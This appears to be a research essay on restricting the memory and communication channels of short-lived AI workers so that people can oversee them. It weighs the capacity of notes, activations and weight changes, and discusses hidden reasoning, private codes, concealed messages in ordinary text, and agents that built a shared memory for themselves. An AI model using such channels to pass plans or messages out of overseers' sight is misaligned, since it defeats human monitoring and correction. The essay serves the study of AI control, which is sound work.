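| A note that replaces the last one | 200 tokens | 3,400 bits |
| Notes that the system keeps | 999 notes of 200 tokens | 3.4 million bits |
| Pages of workers who are waiting for answers | 100 pages of 8,000 tokens | 13.6 million bits |
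| The choice of which task comes next | one of 1,024 tasks | 10 bits |
| Stored activations | one list of 2,048 numbers | 32,768 bits |
| Weights that change between groups of workers | 91 billion numbers | about 1.5 trillion bits |
| The outside world | emails, web pages, files on other computers | no fixed limit |

Real channels usually carry much less than these limits allow. Most sequences of tokens are not sentences, for instance, and training cannot set every weight to a value that a worker has chosen. The channels also reach different workers, since a half-finished page helps only the worker who returns to it. The limits still show why the unit matters, because a rule that allows "one item" of memory could mean a yes or no, or a list of activations with the capacity of more than 1,900 tokens.

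If training changes the weights between groups of workers, as it did for OpenAI's model, one group can pass information to the next through the weights. Sheffield and colleagues count weight changes during a run towards opaque depth, but not those between runs, because they regard training as separate from the system's own reasoning. That is reasonable for measuring hidden reasoning within a run, but it leaves out information passed between groups.

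Christiano's training scheme deliberately uses the weights as a channel by training each new model to imitate a team of earlier ones. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model imitating one with a great capacity for hidden reasoning might pick up dangerous abilities that it could not have developed by itself, such as concealing messages in ordinary text.

A very small memory may also be harder to read. If a worker has a lot to pass on in only 200 tokens, abbreviations and private codes become useful. Sheffield and colleagues mention this risk but are not sure that it outweighs the benefits of a narrow channel. If it does, a developer might be safer with 2,000 tokens of clear English than with 200 tokens that nobody can interpret.

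A fixed format avoids this conflict in some cases. Two hundred yes-or-no entries in Anthropic's feature list can carry at most 200 bits, and a person can see what each bit is supposed to mean. Read-only and append-only stores are intermediate choices, since workers can leave nothing for one another in a read-only store and can erase nothing from an append-only one. But a strict limit on one channel achieves little if a wider one, such as the code in Anthropic's system, stays open.

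### Pressure to restore the memory

Closing all these channels would make the system less useful. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI systems that only compute and leave people to act on the results will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act and learn by themselves. The essay is about tools and agents in general, but memory is part of the difference, because a worker who keeps nothing cannot learn from the task she is doing.

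Removing memory can enormously increase the work a task takes, as it does for the tree that queries single cells and stores no answers. Few real tasks would be affected that badly, but developers already add notes so that sessions don't repeat earlier work, and the July agents built a shared memory for themselves. A limit on memory therefore has to hold up against developers who want better results and, if the workers are capable enough, against the workers too.

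How strong this pressure is depends on what people want the workers to achieve. One researcher who defended factored cognition said the workers don't have to match a person who thinks for a very long time. It would be enough if a large team of non-experts could together match an expert, which might require much less memory. The critic of Christiano's scheme doubted that short-lived workers could do even that, and wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for a single day, would ever invent the wheel.

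Developers also have reasons to change the form of the memory. AI systems currently store memories and exchange messages in text, as Taylor observes, but future ones might use activations or keep updating their weights between sessions. Activations can hold more than a short note, and a model that uses them doesn't have to put its results into words. UK AISI found that experts disagree about whether models that reason without text will replace today's models. Sheffield and colleagues expect that if such models arrive, it may be very easy to let them communicate without text as well.

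Sheffield and colleagues are somewhat less worried about memories that a model reads and writes occasionally than about hidden reasoning at every token. They consider a definition that would ignore very infrequent exchanges, such as one a day or one a week. This may be a fair compromise for a single agent, but it would be a poor one for bounded workers, because a plan that outlasts each worker has to pass through these infrequent exchanges.

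Taylor advises developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs complete enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report the opaque depth of their models and, if they do build models with hidden reasoning, at least to avoid large groups of agents that exchange hidden messages. Both proposals depend on someone noticing when a system changes, and UK AISI warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight relies on.
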